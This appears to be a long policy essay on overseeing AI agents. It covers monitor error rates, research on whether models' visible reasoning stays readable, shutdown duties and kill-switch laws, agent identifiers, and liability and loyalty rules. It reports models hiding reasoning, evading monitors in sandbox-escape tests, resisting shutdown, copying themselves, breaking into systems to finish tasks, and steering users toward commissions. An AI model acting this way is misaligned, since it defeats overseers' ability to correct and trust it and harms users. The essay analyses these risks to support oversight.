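The usual ways of scoring monitors can hide this problem. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it correctly leaves alone. The monitor in the example would score 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94 out of 1. This score is useful for comparing monitors because it doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is in a test. For the same reason, a deployer can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

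The table applies the same calculation to other monitors. One row uses the error rates Anthropic found for the automatic check in Claude Code, and the other rows use invented rates.

| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4% (Anthropic's rates) | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
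| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| The first monitor, plus a second reviewer that confirms 90% of real alarms and dismisses 95% of false ones | 8.6 | 5 | 63% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching the last few harmful actions. The calculation also implies that an alarm is less likely to be real when agents are safer. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the first monitor's alarms would be real.

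A second reviewer adds fairly little work because it examines only 109 actions instead of 10,000. The deployer can therefore use a slower and more capable model for the job. However, the second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two models with similar training may make the same ones.

OpenAI now monitors its own models in several layers, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. First, probes read the model's internal activity, a method the white paper had described as still in its infancy. Then a model reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. Finally, people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. The company has good reason to take monitoring seriously,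 because earlier in the year it took a long time to notice what its agents were doing.

### Whether an agent's reasoning will stay readable

Many monitors depend on the agent's visible reasoning, and there is now good evidence that this reasoning is becoming less reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI laboratories, called monitoring it a "new and fragile opportunity" because it may depend on how developers currently train models.

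The paper described several ways to lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so enough of it could make the reasoning drift away from language that people understand. Developers could reward the reasoning directly, which might make models reason more safely but might also teach them to write acceptable reasoning that has less to do with their decisions. Even rewarding only the final answer can affect the reasoning somewhat, because the same parts of a model often produce both.

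Monitoring a model's reasoning during training can also make the monitoring less effective. If a developer uses the reasoning to find out how a model cheats, and then fixes each method it discovers, the remaining methods will tend to be those the reasoning didn't reveal. The developer should still address the cheating, but it has to be careful about what the next model learns from the fixes.

OpenAI has since studied two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, which leaves the monitor with nothing to read. The other is controlling what the written reasoning shows, which could let a model keep a harmful plan out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that advanced models had little control over their written reasoning and called this reassuring.

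OpenAI's next major study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, was less encouraging. It found that models reason better without a visible chain of thought when their basic training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers called these two abilities imperfect measures, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

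This is consistent with the March result, since an ability can be low and still be rising. But the problem is hard to fix, because better text prediction is one of the main things developers want from basic training. They would have to give up some capability to keep the reasoning readable, or find another way to monitor the agent.

Outside safety researchers had already raised the issue about a product on sale, OpenAI's Astra model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that they thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored both the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report such changes, and the November study.

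Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion by testing models from outside. Its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

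AISI says that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling their visible reasoning when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor with access only to their actions. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

These tests measure whether models can hide their reasoning when asked, not whether they do so on their own initiative. A monitor can still catch a model that could hide a plan but doesn't. But a developer that relies on visible reasoning as evidence of safety will increasingly have to show that the model isn't hiding anything, which is much harder than showing that it can't hide anything.

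One practical response is to make developers report how well monitoring works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. One is that the monitor catches harm, which it fails to do if it is too weak or cooperates with the model it is watching. The conditions are ordered, so when several indicators show a problem, the earliest shows where monitoring first broke down. Publishing the indicators would help customers and regulators compare models, but it would not make the models' reasoning easier to read.

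### How to stop an agent

The two main shutdown proposals of 2023 dealt with different situations. In July, Russell asked the US Senate for a termination duty, which he took from the 2018 guidelines of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit. He also wanted licences and compulsory recalls. The white paper proposed "graceful shutdown", meant to stop an agent without leaving problems behind.

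| | Russell's termination duty | The white paper's graceful shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The provider | The user, with the deployer or data centre as a backup |
| When | When the provider detects certain conditions, such as a system copying itself | Whenever the user chooses, and perhaps automatically at a set level of risk |
| What stops | The system, its copies and any other active software it has created | The agent and its sub-agents, or only one kind of action |
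| What happens to unfinished work | Not covered | The agent prepares a fallback plan in advance |
| Intended force | A legal obligation | A suggested practice that could become a requirement |

Russell's duty covers copies because stopping one copy of an agent is useless if another keeps running elsewhere. The difficulty of stopping every copy depends on what the agent has copied. Every copy of Auto-GPT needed an OpenAI account to use the company's models, so OpenAI could have stopped them all by cutting off those accounts, without finding the computers they ran on. If an agent copied the model itself to someone else's server, the provider would have to find that server before it could stop the copy.

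The provider would also have to show that its off-switch worked. This requirement is useful because a company might otherwise first test the switch during an emergency. Russell gave self-replication as an example of when the provider would have to use the switch, and left legislators to choose the other conditions.

One weakness of this duty is that it begins only when the provider detects something, so a provider that barely monitors its systems would rarely have to shut anything down. A law based on Russell's proposal would therefore also need to require a reasonable standard of monitoring, and false alarms would make that standard hard to set.

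Shavit and colleagues were more concerned with what happens after an ordinary agent stops. In their example, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two of the invitations when its user shuts it down. Two people now expect a meeting that the other three have never heard of. Shavit and colleagues suggested that the agent start a small separate program before it sends anything. If the agent was shut down early, crashed or lost its internet connection, this program would tell the two invitees that the meeting might not happen.

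Such a program could conflict with Russell's duty, which covers any active software the system has created. Read literally, the duty would require the provider to stop the program before it could warn the two invitees. An exception would be harmless for a meeting, but a dangerous agent could use it to leave software running. A regulator would therefore have to limit what a fallback program may do, perhaps to sending a few messages written in advance.

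Fallback plans are also harder to prepare for more complicated work. An agent organising a conference may have paid a deposit on a hall, promised speakers their travel costs and started negotiating with a caterer. A few standard messages could not deal with all of that. Shavit and colleagues recognised that the fallback might itself need to be an agent, which would then need its own monitor and off-switch.

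The white paper suggested letting a user halt one category of action without stopping the whole agent, for instance by withdrawing its access to her bank details. A customer who becomes suspicious of her refund assistant could stop it from accepting offers but let it keep collecting receipts.

Making it cheaper to stop an agent also makes an unreliable monitor more useful. If an alarm is real with probability p, the harm it would prevent is L and an interruption costs C, stopping the agent is worthwhile when:

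p × L > C

With the first monitor in the earlier example, p is about 9%. If a clumsy shutdown costs €50 in lost work and confused invitees, stopping makes sense only when the possible harm exceeds about €576. A good fallback plan that cuts the cost to €5 lowers that threshold to about €58. A deployer with a mediocre monitor might therefore gain more safety by improving its shutdown procedure than by buying a slightly better monitor.

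### Agents and users that don't cooperate

All of this depends on the agent stopping when told to. Shavit and colleagues wanted agents to be unable to block or tamper with a shutdown, whether because of a fault or because staying on would help them reach their goal. They suggested that developers make agents prioritize shutting down on request over everything else. They allowed for exceptions, such as when a faulty agent is still helping in a life-threatening emergency. A deployer can warn the user about the consequences of shutting it down, but an agent that may refuse to stop in an emergency has to decide for itself what counts as one. It seems safer to leave that decision to a person.

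An agent may also start other agents to handle parts of its work, as Auto-GPT could. The white paper said the original user should be able to stop all of them gracefully. The agent program could do this by recording each sub-agent it starts and passing on the order to stop. This is straightforward when they all run inside one program, but much harder if a sub-agent has opened an account with another company and is running there.

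An agent's user may be asleep, unaware of the harm, or using the agent to commit fraud. Shavit and colleagues therefore wanted the deployer and the operator of the data centre where the agent runs to be able to switch it off as well. If these parties could have stopped serious, continuing harm and didn't, they might share responsibility for it. A victim would also need some way to find out whose agent was causing the harm.

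The data centre operator is a useful backup because it can stop an agent that ignores instructions. But it may know only that a customer is running software, not what the software is doing. To make good decisions, it would have to know roughly which agents it hosts, which would create another threat to users' privacy. The white paper also suggested automatic shutdowns modelled on stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. A sudden rush of new jobs from unknown accounts might trigger a shutdown.

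The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who can shut down an agent. A data centre operator might cut off a harmless customer because a competitor complained, or a government might target agents that help its critics. Shavit and colleagues asked what limits would prevent companies and officials from using shutdowns to police harmless activity. A right to a quick appeal would help with a mistaken shutdown, but the agent would have to stay off during the appeal, which could be costly for a business that depends on it.

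### Open models and essential services

Monitoring and shutdown do not work well for a model that anyone can download. Someone who runs both the model and the agent program on her own computer can remove the monitor, delete the log and ignore a request to stop, and no deployer or data centre can shut the agent down instead. If she rents a server, its operator can switch it off, but she can move the files to another one. Russell told the Senate that the spread of open models would make enforcement increasingly difficult and that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible".

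A termination duty would still have some use, since many agents depend on models that run on their developers' computers. But the people most likely to cause deliberate harm have the strongest reason to use a model without these controls, so the duty would work better against accidents than against criminals.

An agent can also become too important to switch off. Shavit and colleagues compared this to the global banking system and the electricity grid, which nobody can shut down without enormous harm. A company may start with an agent that recommends loan decisions, then let it approve small loans, and eventually dismiss the staff who could do the work by hand. The company could still switch the agent off, but its lending would stop.

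The white paper's example of simultaneous failures shows the danger of a large shutdown. A loan company's chatbots fail 1% of the time, and a small team of people handles those cases. If every chatbot fails at once, the team has 100 times as much work and can't cope. An official who orders a developer to switch off a widely used model would cause the same problem at thousands of companies on the same day. The companies could prepare by keeping more staff or arranging to use a second model. But extra staff cost money every day and the emergency may never come, so many companies will be tempted not to prepare.

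### Shutdown rules in 2026

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The 37-page document is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It also ranks human control above finishing a task, which is close to what Shavit and colleagues suggested in 2023.

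The draft addresses a real problem, since the agents that broke into other organisations' systems this year were mostly trying to finish their tasks. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any models, and a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will obey it in a situation nobody tested. Microsoft seems to recognise this, as its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) lists loss of control among the risks it assesses, defined as the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

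American politicians have also returned to the idea of a legal duty. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Slowing a system down could be especially useful when hospitals or banks depend on it.

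California's governor, Gavin Newsom, followed on 18 September with an executive order on shutting down advanced models in emergencies. China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026) reports that the order came after a series of safety and security incidents. It also calls for a panel of experts to develop new safety measures (Chen, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, 2026). Agencies had until 16 November to recommend a mechanism (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026). Recommendations don't oblige developers to do anything, whereas SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

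Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the bill and the order leave the hardest questions dangerously unsettled: who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. What it would turn off matters a great deal for agents, because officials might want to stop one agent, every agent belonging to one customer, or the model itself. Stopping the model would also cut off everyone using it harmlessly.

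The European Union has gone further in binding law, though its rules don't amount to Russell's duty. The AI Act gives the AI Office power over dangerous models, and Article 14 will require a safe way to stop high-risk systems. Article 26 will also require companies that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The two articles don't apply yet, and they probably won't cover an assistant that only handles refunds.

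## Identifying agents and deciding who is liable

When an agent isn't stopped in time, someone has to bear the loss. In the white paper's example, an assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan instead of cheesecake ingredients, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Suppose again that the ticket cost €600. Nobody committed a crime, and at least four parties could have prevented the purchase.

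### Four parties and one plane ticket

The table lists what Shavit and colleagues thought each party could have done, along with an invented but reasonable excuse for each.

| Party | What it could have done | What it might say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model to follow users' goals more reliably | We supplied a general model and had no idea anyone would let it buy plane tickets |
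| Deployer | Blocked purchases until the user approved them | The model made the mistake, and the user had switched on automatic purchases |
| User | Refused to let an unreliable assistant spend money | The company advertised it as an assistant that shops |
| Airline | Required a person to confirm the purchase | We received a valid booking and a valid payment |

Shavit and colleagues thought liability should give people a reason to prevent harm as efficiently as possible. This idea comes from the economics of tort law, the law on compensating people for harm. Suppose the assistant does a million shopping jobs a year, and one in 10,000 ends in an unwanted €600 purchase. Its users lose €60,000 a year in total. The deployer could add a confirmation step for large purchases, which would cost €10,000 a year and prevent 80% of the losses, or €48,000.

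Spending the €10,000 leaves the deployer €38,000 better off if it bears the losses, but mainly benefits the users if they bear them. Users lose only 6 cents per job on average, which is too little to justify studying how the assistant works so they can solve the problem themselves.

This makes the deployer the obvious party to hold liable for the ticket, but who is liable can depend on the setting. The white paper compares two agents that diagnose illnesses. When a doctor uses one in a hospital, more of the responsibility might fall on the doctor. If a company sells the other to the public as a personal diagnostic app, more might fall on the company.

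Shavit and colleagues did not say how to divide liability in general. They proposed that, at a minimum, at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. A human entity can be a company but not an AI system alone. If the airline refunded the user's ticket, nobody else would need to compensate her. The word "direct" excludes wider effects, such as job losses when many companies adopt agents.

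The principle prevents everyone from blaming the software. The white paper mentions a more radical proposal, to make agents legal persons and require insurance for them. The insurance could pay victims, but an agent has no money of its own, so a person or company would still have to pay the premiums.

Shavit and colleagues also wanted to settle in advance how far people would be liable for an agent that had escaped their control. A company that expects to be liable even after losing control of an agent has a stronger reason to keep control.

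### Blame for the person with the least control

A legal system could satisfy the white paper's principle by always blaming the user. Shavit and colleagues recognised that a party might take the blame for something it could not reasonably have prevented. They cited the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident, where misleading instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes.

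Human approval could easily put an agent's user in this position. Suppose the assistant had asked, "Complete purchase for Japanese cheesecake, €600?" and the user had clicked yes without thinking. The record would show that she authorised the purchase, even though the deployer wrote the question, left out the word "flight" and decided how many other requests she would see that day. If courts treated every click as full consent, deployers could transfer their losses to users by adding an approval button. A fairer rule would count approval only when the request clearly described what the user was agreeing to.

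Users can still be partly to blame. If the deployer had warned that the assistant was unreliable with purchases over €100 and the user had overridden that limit, her claim would be weaker. The white paper did not settle how deployers should explain the conditions in which an agent is reliable, or when using it outside those conditions makes the user responsible.

### What an agent identifier would contain

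Someone cheated by a stranger's agent may not know whose agent it was, or even that it was an agent. Shavit and colleagues suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, linking it to its user and other accountable parties. They hoped people would be deterred from using agents for fraud if the fraud could be traced to them.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Visibility into AI Agents*. The simplest identifier shows only that an agent is involved, and a more specific one shows which agent. When an agent contacts a website's software directly, the identifier could be a line in the request's header, the part of a message that describes the sender. A watermark, by comparison, marks only text, images or sound, so it would not show that an agent had moved money.

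The identifier could also lead to an "agent card" with further information:

- about the underlying system, such as test results and previous incidents;
- about this particular agent, such as its goal, tools, permissions and lifetime, and whether another agent started it;
- about the people and companies involved, including the user, the developers and whoever supplies the computers.

Suppose several people report an agent running a financial scam. A regulator could take the identifier from one of its transactions, look up the card, and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. The action log could then show what the agent had done.

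Under the white paper's proposal, identification would be optional in many situations, but other parties could demand it when an agent handles private data or money. A bank asked to transfer €10,000 has much more reason to demand it than a shop selling a €3 bag of flour. Chan and colleagues suggested that banks could turn away agents without an identifier from a trusted deployer. This could work even without a law requiring every agent to register, because people would have little use for an agent that banks and shops refuse to deal with.

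### Forged identifiers and lost anonymity

Anyone can type a false name into a header, so a useful identifier needs proof, usually a digital signature. A registrar checks who is responsible for the agent and issues a certificate. The agent signs each request with a secret key, and the bank uses the certificate to check the signature. The white paper suggested adapting the system of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites.

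Chan and colleagues were inspired by Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free website certificates. A similar service would help people who run their own agents. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and a bank that wants to know whom to sue needs much more. A registrar that inspects identity documents would be slower and more expensive, and criminals could still use stolen documents or keys.

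An agent can also avoid identification by operating a website through a browser, as a person would. Chan and colleagues considered tests to tell agents from people, but warned that these would have to keep working as agents improved. For risky transactions, a bank could ask for proof of a human's identity, although an agent might be able to forge it.

A genuine identifier can also mislead. If a stranger hijacks an agent through prompt injection, the agent's identifier still leads to its user, so an investigator who relied on it alone would blame one of the victims. Identifiers also don't help people who never deal with the agent. If an agent helps a hacker write an attack program, the companies the hacker later attacks never get a chance to ask for the agent's identifier.

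Honest users would lose some anonymity. A person can now compare prices or read about an illness without giving her name to every website. If her agent identified her each time it did these things, its records would become a detailed account of her life. Chan and colleagues warned that governments and deployers could abuse this information, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through a few companies.

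To protect users' privacy, an agent's identifier could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can read but only certain authorities can trace to the owner. Chan and colleagues suggested a similar system, in which investigators would have to show a compelling need or get an independent party's approval before seeing a user's identity. This would protect people better from shops that want to identify them than from a government that controls the approval process.

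Identifiers could also strengthen the largest companies. If banks accepted agents from only three certified deployers, customers would have to use one of them, even if it treated them badly. Chan and colleagues preferred to begin with voluntary standards and limit the number of services that demand identification. They also suggested that courts could consider compliance when deciding how much people who run their own agents should pay for harm. This would reward people for identifying their agents without excluding every agent that lacks an identifier.

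### Proving what the user allowed

An identifier would not have prevented the agent from mistakenly buying the ticket to Japan. The airline would have correctly learned that the agent belonged to a real customer, but to recognise the mistake, it would also have needed to know what she had authorised the agent to buy.

Payment companies have started to build systems that record this. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. The protocol uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A mandate can include conditions such as a maximum price. If the cheesecake user had signed a mandate for groceries costing up to €50, the payment system could have refused the ticket. In October 2025, Visa announced a scheme that helps shops recognise trusted agents.

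A mandate is most useful when the user knows what she wants. "Groceries up to €50" excludes a flight, but "everything I need for a Japanese baking weekend, up to €1,000" arguably doesn't. A signed mandate also gives the deployer evidence against the user, who may have approved a broad mandate because it was the default.

Regulators are interested in such records too. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the Mills Review this year, on how AI will affect personal finance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review called for the FCA and consumers to be able to find out what an agent had done, who had authorised it and what the result was. This would help settle individual complaints and let the FCA look for patterns across many of them.

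### Whose interests an agent serves

An agent can follow its user's instructions and still act against her interests. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel under €220, and two hotels suit her equally well. One costs €170. The other costs €200 and pays the agent's deployer a €25 commission. If a chatbot recommended the second hotel, she could still compare prices before booking. An agent would book it for her, and she might never hear of the cheaper one. A monitor looking for mistakes might find nothing wrong, because the booking meets all her conditions.

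The 2023 rules for chatbots mostly dealt with the content of answers and hardly addressed this problem. The security expert Bruce Schneier raised it in *AI and Trust*, a talk he gave at Harvard in September 2023 and published on his blog that December. He argued that people already treat search engines and shopping sites as their agents, but that these are "double agents" that also work for their owners. Search results, for example, often begin with paid links.

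Schneier expected AI assistants to make this worse because people would talk to them in ordinary language and so tend to think of them as friends. To work well, the assistants would also need to know far more about their users than a search engine does. A company could use both the trust and the information to sell things.

Schneier thought the law already had an answer in fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of doctors, lawyers and accountants to act in their clients' best interests. These professionals have such duties because their jobs require unusual access to people's lives. In 2023 Schneier wanted a similar duty for whoever holds people's data. A shorter version of *AI and Trust* (2024) says more directly that the company controlling an assistant should owe the duty to the user. He also wanted publicly owned and controlled AI models, and laws on transparency and safety with penalties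 large enough to change companies' behaviour.

Schneier's accusation that lawmakers regulate AI systems instead of the people behind them doesn't fairly describe the EU AI Act, which places duties on the companies that supply and use AI. But the Act has no general duty of loyalty. It bans some harmful kinds of manipulation, though the ban probably doesn't cover an agent that books a hotel costing €30 more than necessary.

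Others have since applied the idea to agents. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief published in August 2026, says there is no requirement or standard method for disclosing developers' and deployers' conflicts of interest. It recommends a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. In a report described in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard makes a similar argument, comparing AI agents to lawyers and estate agents, who have duties to their clients.

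In the United States, Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote in a June summary of the draft AI AGENT Act that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". The word "like" leaves room for argument about how strict the duty would be.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, has proposed more modest principles for contracts that consumers make through digital assistants. Suppliers would have to disclose conflicts of interest and let consumers control how an assistant makes contracts and switch it off. The traveller would learn about the commission and could change the assistant's settings, but the supplier could still accept the money.

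Disclosure is easier to require than loyalty, but many users will ignore another notice. A strict duty of loyalty would protect them better but might end free assistants that depend on commissions. It would also be hard to enforce, since a model's tendency to choose one hotel may come from its training and not appear in any written instruction. A regulator could test for this by giving an agent the same booking task many times, with and without a commission. If the agent chose the expensive hotel in 50% of trials without the commission and 70% with it, the regulator could ask the deployer to explain the difference.

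An agent's loyalty to its user also needs limits. Reed and colleagues note that an agent may put its user's aims ahead of other people's interests, such as those of the user's customers. A refund assistant should try to get the whole €90 back, but it shouldn't invent a fault in the headphones.

### Contracts made by software

People who think existing law is sufficient have a good argument about contracts. A court can hold someone to a purchase her software made without deciding whether the software intended anything. The United Nations commission on trade law confirmed this approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, as Reed and colleagues describe it, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an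 unintended way.

Under that rule, the cheesecake user would probably have to pay for the ticket. The airline saw an ordinary booking and had no reason to suspect that she didn't want one. That seems fair to the airline, which would struggle to do business if customers could cancel by blaming their software. It is much less fair to the user, but she might still have a claim against the deployer.

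Identifiers and mandates could change who is liable, as well as help to find that party. If the airline received a mandate for €50 of groceries along with the booking, it should have realised that something was wrong. Some sellers would then have a reason not to look at mandates, so a law would have to cover what a seller should have checked as well as what it knew.

The European Law Institute also treats the assistant's actions as the consumer's own, while keeping her rights under consumer law. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This right would help a user whose assistant bought the wrong mixer, but it does not cover plane tickets.

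To recover the €600, the user would need to show that the deployer had broken its contract or been careless. The deployer wrote the contract and has most of the evidence. Even if she has a good case, a lawyer could easily cost more than the ticket.

### Two European liability laws

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI prove their case. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI system did, leaving the company to prove otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

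The cheesecake user lost little by this, because the directive covered claims outside contract and she had a contract with the deployer. It would have been more useful to people who have no contract to rely on and even less idea how an agent works, such as someone whose reputation it had damaged.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

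This is a big improvement for some victims of agents. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that people don't use for work, so a family may have a claim if an agent deletes its photographs. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither the €600 ticket nor the €50 that the refund assistant gave away would qualify. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably describes Auto-GPT as Richards first released it.

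### What British regulators said in 2026

Four British regulators have made the most detailed recent case for relying on existing law: the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) and published the paper *The Future of Agentic AI* in March. According to the law firm Ashurst's *DRCF* briefing, all four held that existing UK law applies to agents. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and what each regulator is doing.

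Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* explains that the CMA advises traders who use agents to have people regularly review the agents' performance, including how they handle refunds and complaints, and to correct problems promptly. This would help the headphone customer if the shop's agent wrongly refused her claim, but it would help her less if her own assistant accepted a bad offer.

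The ICO was equally firm that companies can't blame their software. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes ICO official Richard Nevinson as saying in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The same month, the ICO asked companies for evidence about agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the questions covered security, logging and who counts as the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

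The ICO said that data protection law applies to AI agents, but it still had to ask who the controller is. This matters because the controller has most of the duties under that law. If a user tells an agent to plan a holiday and the agent sends her passport details to six travel companies, it is unclear who decided to share them.

On 16 November the four DRCF regulators sent ministers a joint letter about personal agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement had not been "consistently early or open". He praises the regulators but points out that nobody senior in government has explained how people's agents should deal with public services. A mistake in a benefits claim may be much harder to put right than a bad purchase.

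Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain that month. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), dated 24 November, says the regulator had explained Meta's responsibilities before the launch and that Meta must make sure its products comply. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The statement makes clear who is responsible for data protection but doesn't settle who pays when Muse buys the wrong thing.

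### Whether users know and control enough

Reed and colleagues, writing in July, before the joint statement, agreed that the basic tools of regulation still work. But they argued that regulators hold businesses responsible for an activity on the false assumption that those businesses understand its risks and can control them. A business that uses an agent may be unable to do either. By "users" they mainly mean regulated businesses, such as banks, but a consumer usually knows even less about her agent.

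One explanation for why liability is hard to assign is that no company in the supply chain knows all the risks. The developer knows some of the ways its model fails, but not how a particular bank will use it. The deployer adapts the model, often with less technical skill than the developer. The bank understands its customers, but may never hear about the model's weaknesses, because suppliers keep them confidential or haven't discovered them. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined, even if every company made reasonable choices.

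Reed and colleagues argue that agents are less predictable than employees, which weakens the comparison with employers, who are responsible for their staff without being able to read their minds. An agent may confuse correlation with cause or take risks that its user never would, and its explanation of what it did may be untrue. They also note that legal responsibility for agents and machines usually depends on what someone could have foreseen and what precautions they took.

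Their argument is stronger against blaming a user for a particular strange decision than against holding a business responsible for using an agent. A bank may be unable to predict which loan an agent will wrongly approve, but it can still decide whether the agent may approve loans, and up to what amount. Reed and colleagues largely accept this. They want businesses to restrict agents by technical means, and would keep primary responsibility with the user while giving a share to suppliers that created or increased the risk.

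In practice, regulators have also rejected autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no one had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its results is responsible for them.

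That was the right outcome for the applicants, but strict responsibility can discourage businesses from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that a business that does little monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself. A finding made for one regulator can also reveal breaches of another's rules. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating poor monitoring as a breach in itself.

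Where the law requires reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest judging an agent by whether it did at least as well as a person would have in the same situation. British law already sets a similar standard for self-driving vehicles. The standard gives a clear answer for the flight to Japan, since no competent human assistant would have bought the ticket. The €40 settlement is harder, because a cautious person might have accepted it to avoid a long dispute. The standard also doesn't account for scale, since a widely used agent can repeat the same mistake in thousands of shops, while a poor employee's mistakes are limited to one.

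Reed and colleagues would involve the supply chain to give users more knowledge. The FCA already requires financial companies to get promises from the firms they outsource work to, such as to cooperate with the regulator and disclose serious problems. Similar terms could cover agents. A large bank can negotiate them, but the user in the cheesecake example can only accept the deployer's terms or go without the assistant.

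Regulators could also supervise suppliers directly. The British Treasury can already designate companies whose failure would threaten the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expected it to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. They warned that foreign governments may object and that a supplier could face contradictory rules from many countries. Microsoft helped fund their research, but that is not an obvious reason to distrust their proposals, which would give companies like Microsoft more duties.

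The FCA took a step in this direction in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial companies. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. The FCA might therefore regulate a company whose assistant took out a loan to pay for the flight to Japan. The company's position would be less clear if the assistant only entered the user's card details on the airline's website.
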